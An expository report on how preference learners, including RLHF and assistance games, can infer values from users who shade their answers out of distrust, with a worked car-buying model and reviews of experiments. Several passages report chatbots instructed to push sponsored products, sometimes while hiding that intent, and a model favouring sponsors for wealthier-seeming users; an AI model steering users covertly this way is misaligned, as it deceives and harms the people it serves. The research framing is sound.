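# Inferring what people value when they hedge their answers to an AI they distrust

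## Why people who distrust an assistant shade what they tell it

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to find out what people want. A preference learner is a system that estimates what a person wants from her statements, choices or ratings and acts on the estimate, for example by recommending a film, drafting a letter or buying a car. Here, a "report" is anything she gives the learner as information about her values, whether an answer, a ranking, a rating or a bid.

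The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second program learns to score answers so that its scores match their picks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer i has a hidden score r_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

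P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

This formula allows for a judge who sometimes picks the worse answer by mistake, but not for one who does so strategically. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even methods built for people who disagree with one another typically take their feedback as honest. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) describe a broader assumption of this kind: developers assume that a user's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm behind it. They would therefore infer that a Facebook user who skips a post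 dislikes it, when she may like it but skip it because she expects a click to bring her fifty more of the same. In a lab experiment that Cen and colleagues cite, over half of users consciously adapted their behaviour in some such way.

### The assistance game

In one setting, sincerity follows from the players' interests and doesn't have to be assumed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same payoff at every step, and it depends on a parameter θ (theta) that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what she does. Later authors mostly call this an assistance game.

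Suppose she can simply state θ, and the robot believes her. It then takes the action with the highest payoff under the true θ, and because that payoff is also hers, she cannot do better. If she states a false value θ′, the robot takes the action that is best for θ′, which under the true θ is at most as good. Write a(θ) for the action the robot takes when it believes θ, and U for the shared payoff:

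U(a(θ′); θ) ≤ U(a(θ); θ) for every false report θ′.

When a person and a robot have identical payoffs, lying gains the person nothing and will often hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that identical payoffs give the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone writing either aim into the game.

Teaching can look a little like lying. In one example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Let θ be 0.52. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior view of θ would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes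 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person who behaves this way pedagogic, as opposed to literal. A departure from literal behaviour can therefore leave the learner better informed, and a learner that treats every such departure as evasion will misread a cooperative user.

Researchers have since applied the idea to problems much larger than paperclips. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft. The task had more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant reduced a simulated builder's own actions from about 200 to 158. They propose replacing RLHF with assistance games, partly because the assistant's reward depends on the user's real goal and not on her ratings, so it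 gains nothing by fooling her. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language-model agents that must decide when to ask a question. Both setups assume that the assistant is on the user's side. That assumption is harmless in Minecraft, because a builder has little to lose if the assistant knows the plan of the house.

### When the shared payoff is only a promise

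The argument against lying works only if the payoff is shared and the human believes it is. Suppose she thinks the assistant may be maximising somebody else's payoff. Then a(θ) may be the action that best serves that other party given her true wants, and it need not be good for her. The inequality can fail, and the assistant may be able to use accurate knowledge of her against her. In the original game only the human's values are hidden, but here the assistant's objective is hidden from her too.

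People shade their answers because of what they believe the assistant's objective is, even if they are wrong. A user who distrusts a trustworthy assistant gives it the same shaded answers they would give an untrustworthy one, so the problem affects honest developers too.

Users have reason to doubt commercial assistants. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the assistant can make purchases for its user and may weigh price, availability and reviews against the user's budget when it shops. OpenAI told Digiday that it does not use information from the assistant to target advertisements, but it did not rule out advertisements in the assistant later. Users have no easy way to check the company's claim about targeting.

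Watching an assistant at work does not reliably show a user whether to trust it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book through either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants chose one, against 22.4% with search. Only 22.3% of the people given this chatbot reported any steering, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent. The experiment did not measure how candid people were, so it is not evidence of hedging. If anything, it suggests that many people trust too readily. But it does show that a user's distrust can rest on very little that she has observed in the assistant itself, and so may fall on the wrong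 assistants.

People can also get worse advice when an assistant knows accurate facts about them. In *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict*, an interview with Yashee, the Princeton researcher Ryan Liu described tests of chatbots that had an incentive to favor a sponsor. In one setting, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored product 74% of the time to users whose requests revealed a high income, and 27% of the time to users who seemed poor. A few settings and models showed the reverse. A well-off shopper who seemed poor would therefore usually have received better advice, though not always.

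### What counts as hedging

Distrust here means the harm a person expects if the learner knows her accurately. It equals the probability she gives to the learner being misaligned (serving some interest opposed to hers) times the damage if it is. Hedging means deliberately shading, blurring or withholding a report because of how the learner might use it. A buyer shades when she names a limit below her real one, and blurs when she says "somewhere under ten". People withhold when they share health details with a chatbot but not their names, a pattern that *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) draws from earlier research.

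Many inaccurate reports involve no hedging. A useful test for hedging is to imagine that the person becomes certain the learner works for her alone, and nothing else changes. Any part of the report that would then change was hedging.

Random error would not change if people trusted the assistant more, since a tired judge can click on the wrong answer however much she trusts the system. Such slips fall on both sides of the truth. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for them, and with enough choices the learner can average them out. Hedging shifts answers in the same direction every time, so more data doesn't correct it. If a thousand buyers all understate their limits, a learner that takes their answers at face value will produce an estimate that is too low and assign it high confidence.

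Unconscious bias would not change either, nor would difficulty in putting a wish into words. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes the problem that people may lack conscious access to their own preferences from the problem that they may also have reason to misrepresent them where incentives conflict. The first problem can be large even without a conflict. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects' pay depended on how well an AI agent captured their attitude to risk, yet about half still conveyed their preferences better through their choices than through their written instructions.

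Misreporting meant to outvote other people is deliberate, which makes it easier to confuse with hedging. Suppose three colleagues share a thermostat that sets the average of their requests. Two want 19 degrees and ask for 19. The third wants 22 and asks for 28, which brings the average to exactly 22. He trusts the thermostat completely, so proof that it is trustworthy would not stop him from misreporting, though it would stop a hedger. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows how this arises as soon as an assistance game has several humans with different wants, since the robot maximises the sum of their payoffs while each human cares about her own. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in RLHF, a single labeller who misreports in this way can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everyone else.

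Real reports mix all of these. A buyer may know her limit only to within a thousand dollars and shade it by another two thousand.

### A buyer with a limit of nine

One example will run through the rest of the discussion. A woman asks a buying assistant to find her a used car, and the assistant asks for the most she would pay. Her true limit is 9 (all prices are in thousands of dollars). She fears that the assistant serves the seller, who would use a high estimate of her limit to charge her a high price. She can say any number she likes, and she chooses the one that makes this total as small as possible:

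(distrust × the assistant's estimate) + (report − true value)² / 2.

The first term is the harm she expects from the estimate. Her distrust is the rate at which this harm grows, so at a distrust of 3, every extra thousand in the estimate adds 3 units of expected harm. She might reach 3 because she thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant serves the seller and that, if it does, each extra thousand will do her 5 units of damage. A 30% chance and 10 units of damage would also give 3.

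The second term is the penalty she bears for shading itself: unease at saying something untrue, the effort of keeping the story straight, and the risk of embarrassment. Fickinger and colleagues describe a natural cost of lying, which in their model arises because people show what they want through work whose results they keep. Because the term squares the gap between her answer and the truth, the penalty is small for slight understatements and rises quickly for larger ones. Understating by one thousand carries a penalty of 0.5 units, by two thousand 2 units, and by three thousand 4.5.

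The two terms meet through the weight on reports, which is how far the assistant's estimate moves when her report moves by one unit. At a weight of 1 the assistant takes her at her word, and at a weight of 0 it ignores her. Write r for the report, v for the true value, d for distrust and w for the weight. The estimate is then w × r, plus perhaps a constant that she cannot influence. Raising r slightly adds d × w to the first term and r − v to the second, and at the best report these changes cancel:

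d × w + (r − v) = 0, so r = v − w × d.

In words, report = true value − weight × distrust. With a true value of 9, a weight of 1 and a distrust of 3, she says 6. The sums for nearby answers, with the estimate equal to the report, confirm it:

| She says | Expected harm from the estimate | Cost of shading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| 6 | 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
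| 5 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

If she knew the assistant gave her answer only half weight, she would say 7.5. If she knew it ignored her answer, she would say 9, her true answer, because shading it would have a downside and no benefit. An assistant can therefore learn the truth most easily when it doesn't use it, a problem this report returns to later.

The formula comes from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which studies people and firms that adjust their data to get a better decision from whoever reads it. One example is shoppers who browse so as to resemble customers with little to spend. The agent in the model picks data x to maximise mγy − (x − η)²/2, where y is the decision, η is the data she would give if nothing depended on it, γ is how much she gains from a higher y, and m is the general size of the stakes. The solution is x = η + mβγ, where β is the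 weight. For the car buyer, m = 1 and γ = −3, which is negative because she wants the estimate low. Treating γ as distrust is an addition to the model, which covers any motive for changing the data.

The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the buyer's wish to be well served if the assistant is honest. An honest assistant that believes her limit is 6 will never show her the excellent car at 8. *Purchase history and product personalization* (2021) treats this as the basic trade-off in telling a firm what one likes, because the same information brings better-fitting products and higher prices. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) finds a similar tension in deciding how much to disclose to an AI that may not be aligned. Her wish to be well served is easy to add to the model. Suppose an error in the estimate hurts her as much as an equal error in the report, so that the total gains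 a third term, (estimate − true value)²/2. If her words get full weight, she then shades by half as much and says 7.5, the same answer that the simpler model gives for a buyer whose words get half weight.

The example also assumes that she knows the weight and that the question isn't designed to steer her. The second assumption can be wrong even when the user is truthful. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping platform that asks mainly about the features on which a sponsored product excels, so honest answers lead to the wrong purchase.

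In the simple version, an assistant that knew the weight was 1 and the distrust 3 could add 3 to her answer of 6 and get 9. Can an assistant learn enough about her distrust to make this correction, and would it still work once she expected the assistant to add the 3 back? What can the assistant infer from the missing 3 about her beliefs, including whose side she thinks it is on?

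## Testing whether reports are hedged

Before an assistant can correct the buyer's answer, someone has to establish that people like her hedge their answers. A single answer can't show this, because a report of 6 could come from a buyer with a limit of 9 and a distrust of 3, or from a buyer with a limit of 6 who reports it truthfully.

To test for hedging, researchers hold people's values fixed, vary what people believe about how a learner will use their reports, and check whether the reports change. They usually hold values fixed by assigning people to groups at random, because two large random groups will have about the same values on average. Suppose every buyer will pay at most 9, and distrusts the assistant enough to understate that limit by 3 if it will use their answer. Half are told that the assistant will take their answer at face value, and they say 6. The other half are told that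 it will ignore their answer, and they say 9. The difference of 3 is the hedge. Buyers with no distrust would say 9 in both groups.

Most experiments so far vary how people think their reports will be used, but not whose side the learner is on. They can therefore detect any tailoring of reports to their expected use, whether it is hedging or helpful teaching, as in the paperclip-and-staple example.

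### A music player that ignored its listeners

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive listeners from strategic ones. A naive listener responds to each song Z with the behaviour B that gives her the most enjoyment, U(Z, B), at that moment. A strategic listener chooses her behaviour to maximise the expected total of U over all the songs still to come, given what she believes about how the algorithm picks them. A naive listener's behaviour doesn't depend on that belief or on how many songs lie ahead. If changing either one changes what people do, they are not all naive, regardless of how the algorithm actually works.

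The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people. They analysed 657 of them, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme readings. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what the listener did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

Half the participants heard that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The other half heard that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the remaining third nothing about the method.

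People who believed that likes counted used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who believed that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues' summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. Compared with the uninformed group, the likes group was up by 2.9 and the listening-time group was down by 3.0. The fall is more informative because nobody had mentioned likes to the listening-time group. Those participants seem to have assumed from the start that likes matter, as they might on Spotify, and to have used the buttons less once they heard that listening time counted. The promise of personal recommendations separately added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips in the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls.

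Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that participants were only trying to please the experimenters. First, each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and neither version hinted at which behaviour mattered, yet the promise of recommendations changed every measure. Second, participants changed behaviours that the instructions did not mention, for example by giving fewer likes. Third, the promise added 5.6 fast skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people. This third reason is weaker, since young and old may have different ideas of how to please.

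Part of the result may have another explanation, which is that people who expect a personal reward pay more attention and click more on everything. If participants were steering the algorithm, those who were promised recommendations should also have reacted more strongly when told what it tracked, but Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign that they did. The fall in likes is harder to explain by attention alone.

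After the experiment, participants answered an open question about whether they ever "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the replies in ten runs. On average, it classed 47% as clearly describing strategic behaviour, 28% as describing none and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is a rough estimate, because it had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question itself gave examples of strategic behaviour.

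The replies also mix very different motives. One participant was teaching the algorithm by giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and punk in general. Another was blurring their preferences, and described giving likes to things they disliked and leaving the room while unwanted videos played in order to be "purposefully unpredictable". Even this blurring may not come from distrust. Someone who hides an interest because the algorithm overreacts to every click would still hide it from an algorithm that worked on their behalf but overreacted in the same way. Participants who browse privately because they expect embarrassing advertisements come closer to the car buyer.

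In their earlier theoretical work, Cen and colleagues show that strategic behaviour by users can raise a platform's payoff if its interests and the users' are close enough, because users supply cues it would otherwise miss. But it also makes data collected under one algorithm a poor guide to what people would do under another. If a platform announced that its algorithm would use listening time instead of likes, and likes then fell, it could easily mistake the fall for a loss of interest in the music.

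### Where school priority ends

School admissions can show whether people hedge their reports when the stakes are real and there is no experimenter to please. *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) uses five years of kindergarten applications from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where families ranked up to three programmes. Each school first considered the children who had ranked it first, and turned to second choices only if seats remained. Children had priority at the two schools closest to home, but a family that ranked a popular nearby school second usually lost that benefit because first choices had already filled the school. A family whose favourite was a popular school across town could therefore do better by ranking a popular nearby school first.

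Nobody assigned families at random, so the comparison uses geography. A child has priority at the second-closest school but not at the third-closest. Families just on either side of the boundary where a school goes from second-closest to third-closest live almost the same distance from it, but only those on one side have priority there. Both groups should want the school about equally, so if they all ranked sincerely, the share ranking it first would change smoothly across the boundary.

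Instead, the share drops by 5.75 percentage points. Agarwal and Somaini repeated the calculation for popular and less popular schools, and for a placebo line halfway between the closest and second-closest schools, where priority stays the same. They also split families by whether their children qualified for free or cheaper school lunches. Children who qualified competed for separate seats, and fewer schools turned them away.

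| Change in first-choice share at the line, in percentage points | All schools | Popular schools | Other schools | Placebo line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families | −5.75 | −7.27 | −2.06 | 0.07 |
| Paying for lunch | −7.44 | −11.07 | −1.22 | 1.88 |
| Free or cheaper lunch | −3.55 | −1.47 | −5.23 | −3.55 |

The pattern mostly fits the incentives. The drop is largest among families who pay full price for school lunch and at popular schools, where they lose the most by wasting their priority. It nearly disappears at the placebo line. But families who get free or reduced-price lunches show a bigger drop at the less popular schools, which doesn't fit. That estimate is imprecise, and Agarwal and Somaini treat it as inconclusive.

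Parents might also have chosen their homes to get priority at a school they already wanted, in which case values would differ across the line. Agarwal and Somaini looked for this and found no sign that priority affected house prices or the number of families living in an area. They leave a fuller study of families' housing choices to later work.

The result does not hold in every city. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, earlier researchers found that the average quality of the schools families ranked did not change when neighbourhood boundaries moved. Agarwal and Somaini suggest this is because Cambridge published its rules and had used them for years, while Charlotte had not made its exact procedure clear. People can tailor a report only to a use they know or guess at, so the weight in the buyer's formula should be the one she believes applies.

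The Cambridge parents were competing with other people, like the colleague at the thermostat, rather than hedging against a school board they thought hostile. Still, their behaviour shows that people will misstate what they want on an official form, even about something as important as a child's school, when they can see how the form will affect them.

### People who know they are training an AI

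A more direct approach is to tell people that an AI will learn from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. They analysed responses from 213 people, who each received 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. About half the participants had been told that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

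Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) but responded no differently to fair ones. They gave up a little money to do this. The bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost at most 15 cents.

Participants may have rejected more unfair offers out of self-interest, because a fairer AI would offer them more later. But in a second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would meet, and they too rejected more unfair offers. According to WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, a report from the researchers' university, the shift held even when participants were told that nobody in the study would face the AI.

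That last result makes the behaviour look less like a calculation, because rejecting an offer to train an AI that nobody will meet brings no benefit inside the study. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the team did not ask about motives and that the set-up may have brought out people's natural dislike of unfair offers. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested the two explanations against each other. In its three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Someone who wanted the most money would accept unfair offers now to teach the AI to accept them too. Participants rejected them, which the researchers read as a sign of intuition more than deliberation.

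Hedging is deliberate by definition, but a person's report can also change unintentionally, because she feels watched or because the word "training" makes her think about how people ought to behave. A difference between two groups' reports does not show which of these caused it.

People can also keep shifting their reports after the reason to do so is gone. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had previously trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate. An assistant that stops using people's answers, and tells them so, may still get shaded answers for a while.

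Assessment by AI is closer to the car buyer's position, because the assessor works for somebody else. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that in candidate selection, such as for a job, people presented themselves as more analytical when an AI was assessing them, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical qualities. Such a guess about what the assessor wants can change people's reports whether or not it is right.

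### What judges believe a machine can do

People who train an AI by comparing two answers or two video clips have less obvious room for strategy, but their choices may still depend on what they believe about the system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a judge who compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a long detour. A judge who thinks the car drives well will favour the short road, while one who doubts it will favour the detour, although both want a quick and safe arrival.

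They write this into the Bradley-Terry formula by changing what the scores measure:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(αS₁) / (exp(αS₁) + exp(αS₂)), with S = Σ γᵗ A_belief(sₜ, aₜ).

The sum runs over the steps of a clip. At step t the car is in situation sₜ and takes action aₜ. The advantage, A_belief, is how much better the outcome would be if the car took aₜ and then drove as the judge believes it drives, compared with driving that way from the start. The factor γ lets later steps count for less, and α sets how reliably the judge picks the clip with the higher score. An established version of the formula assumes that the car will drive perfectly after aₜ. A learner using that version would take the doubtful judge's choice of the detour as evidence that she cares little about speed.

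To see whether real judges behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared a faster clip with a more cautious one in 15 pairs, all showing legal driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either other group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

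It is less certain that the video left people's values unchanged. Watching a crash may lower a person's opinion of the car, but it may also make her care more about safety, at least for the next half hour. Dandekar and colleagues found that participants who had seen the crash wrote more critically about the car's skills, which supports the first effect but doesn't rule out the second.

The beliefs in this study are about the car's ability. A judge who prefers the detour because she thinks the car is clumsy is not hedging, since she would make the same choice even if she were certain that its makers cared only about her interests. The study is still relevant because it shows that a belief about the machine can change a report and be mistaken for a value in the kind of comparison that developers use for training.

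### How common is strategic reporting?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They argue that users have only a crude understanding of recommender systems and that much of the manipulation would be friendly, such as trying to promote a favourite musician. They also expect franker communication between system and user to build trust and weaken the motive to manipulate. These are predictions by people at Google Research, who offer no measurements to support them.

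Boutilier and colleagues disagree with Cen and colleagues partly over what counts as "strategic". Suppose a listener picks a song she doesn't much like because she hopes to hear more of the same artist. Cen and colleagues call her strategic. Boutilier and colleagues say she is merely planning, as long as she thinks the system is trying to serve her. They reserve "strategic" for cases such as a user who believes the system is pushing content regardless of her interests and acts to stop it. Under that definition, the thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song isn't strategic, and much of the shift in likes may not be either.

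The remaining cases are close to hedging as defined here, but we can't tell from the music-player study how common they are, because the 47% includes both helpers and hiders. The forecast could be right about hedging even if tailored reports are widespread, but it is harder to defend as a claim about misreporting in general. Even in Cambridge, though, Agarwal and Somaini estimate that about a third of families ranked sincerely whether or not it benefited them.

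How much people shade their answers probably depends on what they stand to gain. In the music-player study, the promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among frequent users of music services and 1.5 among infrequent ones. Cen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to higher-stakes settings such as news or labour markets. Buying a car has higher stakes than choosing a playlist, and a buyer can guess how a seller would use the most she would pay without knowing how algorithms work. If the music results are misleading about her, they are more likely to understate than overstate how much she shades her answers.

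### From a group's average to one buyer

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only the average amount of hedging. Suppose buyers who expect the assistant to use their answers report limits 3 lower, on average, than buyers who expect it to ignore them. Every buyer in the first group may be understating their limit by 3, or half may be understating by 6 while the other half tell the truth. In the second case, if every buyer's true limit is 9, the honest ones say 9 and the others say 3. An assistant that adds 3 to every answer then estimates limits of 12 and 6, which are right on average but each wrong by 3.

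An average difference of zero is also weak evidence that people answered truthfully. If half the buyers understate by 2 to get a lower price and the other half overstate by 2 to see better cars, the average difference will be zero even though nobody told the truth. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that opposite reactions may have cancelled out in their data, and that they cannot say how many participants behaved strategically or what any one participant did.

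Testing the same person twice may not reveal a hedge. She may remember her first answer and stick to it, or she may keep hedging out of habit, as Treiman and colleagues' results from returning participants suggest.

The comparison group can also be misleading if its members are already hedging. Cen and colleagues told their uninformed participants to behave as they would on a service like Spotify, so these participants used whatever tactics they use there. If one group of car buyers believes its answers get full weight and another believes its answers get half weight, the first group says 6 and the second says 7.5. The gap of 1.5 is only half of the first group's hedge, which is 3.

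None of these experiments varied what people believed about whose side the learner was on. To test for distrust, researchers have to reassure people, and distrustful people may not believe them. The music player experiment did not have this problem. Suppose the assistant promises the buyer that it will ignore her answer, and she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the promise is true. She then acts as if her answer had a weight of two-thirds, and says 7. Without the promise she would have said 6, so the test shows a difference of 1, although her hedge was 3. Such a test will tend to miss the largest share of the hedging among the people who trust the assistant least.

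## Separating what people want from how much they distrust

Even if researchers have shown that buyers of this kind shade their answers, the assistant still has to work out what one buyer wants from her answer of 6 alone. At full weight, any limit that is 6 more than her distrust fits that answer, such as a limit of 9 with a distrust of 3, a limit of 6 with no distrust, or a limit of 12 with a distrust of 6.

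Repeating the question only makes the assistant more certain that her limit minus her distrust is 6, which is still one equation with two unknowns. Asking about other cars doesn't help, because ten cars give ten answers but involve eleven unknowns (ten limits and her distrust). Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of such data could single out one explanation.

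Three general results show that watching alone is not enough, even if the learner sees everything she does in every situation.

### Any wish can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it. The planner p covers everything that lies between wanting and doing, including her biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, π:

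p(R) = π.

The learner must infer R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π perfectly, so it can already predict what she would do in any situation, and prove that every possible R is still consistent with π. Whatever R is, they can choose a planner that produces π regardless of what she wants. In the buyer's case, this planner means she says 6 whatever her limit is, so her answer fits a limit of 2 as well as a limit of 50.

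A learner that prefers simple explanations will probably favour this planner, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Every explanation has to account for her behaviour, and the absurd one contains almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to include how strong each of her biases is and where it applies, so its shortest program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step from what psychologists know about biases, but don't prove it.

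Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite. Suppose we start with the true explanation, reverse the sign of every score in R, and have the planner reverse the signs back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only a few symbols longer, but it now describes a buyer who wants to overpay and always acts against her own wishes. An assistant that believed this would look for the worst deal it could find.

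These results apply to a learner that assumes nothing about planners. People often agree when they guess what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a learner cannot get them from observation alone.

An observer can learn more about a person's preferences if it assumes more about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can find her favourite action in each situation, but in general it can learn nothing about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she picks better actions more often, following an exponential rule like the one in the Bradley-Terry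 model, it can estimate the score she gives each action to within a known error.

The car formula is a very strong assumption of this sort. It rules out a buyer who says 6 regardless of her limit and a buyer who wants to overpay. Her distrust is the only part of her planner that remains unknown, but that is enough to prevent us from inferring her limit.

### When being known has a price

*The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) shows that assuming people act rationally, as the buyer does, is not enough to separate what they want from how much they distrust the observer. In its example, Alice chooses among political blogs while somebody watches. She knows the watcher will infer that she prefers the blog she picks to all the others on offer, so she cares about both what she reads and what her choice discloses. Even if blog a is her favourite,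 she may pick b because she would rather have the watcher think she likes b best.

Cummings and colleagues place two restrictions on her preferences. First, for any given blog, she would rather disclose less than more. Second, if she prefers blog a to blog b when both choices would disclose the same thing, she still prefers a to b if what they both disclose changes. The second restriction ensures that she has a real taste in blogs for the watcher to discover.

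He still learns nothing about her underlying taste. For any record of choices, one from each menu, and any ranking of the blogs, some set of preferences obeys both restrictions, has that ranking as its underlying taste, and leads to exactly those choices. Alice therefore always has what Cummings and colleagues call an "alibi", however cleverly the watcher designs the menus. The result also holds if Alice thinks he knows that she guards her privacy, or that he knows that she knows this, and so on to any depth.

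The proof treats each combination of a blog and a disclosure as a dot, and draws an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first has to rank higher. There are three sources of arrows:

- her taste, which links different blogs with the same disclosure;
- her dislike of disclosure, which links a blog to the same blog with more disclosed;
- her actual choices, which link the option she took to each option she passed over.

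If the arrows never form a loop, a standard lemma turns them into a complete ranking. They don't form one, and an example shows why. Suppose she picks b from a menu of a, b and c. One arrow leads to the dot for a, with the disclosure "a beats b and c". Only picking a from that menu would disclose exactly this, and she picked b, so no choice arrow starts from any dot with that disclosure. A path can continue from there only by moving to larger disclosures, and no arrow leads back to a smaller one, so the path can't return to its start.

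The alibi works because every disclosure can have its own price, unrelated to the price of any other. Cummings and colleagues therefore propose an additive model, in which the prices have to fit together:

value of choosing x = u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every rejected option y.

Here u(x) is her enjoyment of x, and v(x, y) is the penalty she feels for letting the watcher know that she prefers x to y. The same penalty now recurs in different menus, so a record of choices can contradict the model. Suppose Alice picks a from a menu of a and b, but switches to b when d is added. Adding d changes the comparison only by adding the penalties v(a, d) and v(b, d), so v(a, d) must be larger than v(b, d). If adding d to a menu of b and c makes her switch from b to c, then v(b, d) is larger than v(c, d). If adding d to a menu of c and a makes her switch from c to a, then v(c, d) is larger than v(a,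 d). These three inequalities can't all hold, so nobody who fits the model makes all three switches. Checking for such cycles catches some violations. Cummings and colleagues also give a complete test, but just writing it down takes time that grows faster than exponentially.

Even when a record passes the test, it may not reveal her tastes. With only a and b on the menu, she picks a if u(a) − v(a, b) exceeds u(b) − v(b, a), and the watcher can't separate the enjoyment, u, from the penalty, v. The assistant has the same problem with the buyer, because her total also adds the harm of being known to another term. Alice's switches are informative because d changes what her choice discloses without changing a or b. To learn the buyer's limit, the assistant needs to change what she expects from being known without changing what the car is worth to her.

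### A bias that looks like a different world

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI that sees only a user's choices can tell that she is biased. Their user repeatedly chooses from a set of options, each of which works with a fixed probability. She learns from the results, which the AI doesn't see. To make each choice, she draws a plausible success rate for every option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

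Her bias lies in how she registers results. She counts a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that works with probability μ then seems to her to work with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that works 60% of the time seems to a biased user to work 51% of the time. Compare her with an unbiased user whose option really does work 51% of the time, and whose other options are adjusted by the same formula. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make any given first choice and equally likely to register a success after it. They are therefore equally likely to hold any given beliefs before the second choice, and likewise before every later one. This makes each possible sequence of choices equally likely for both users, so no method can use their choices to tell them apart.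 In simulations with records of up to 800 choices, several methods, including the best possible one, were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

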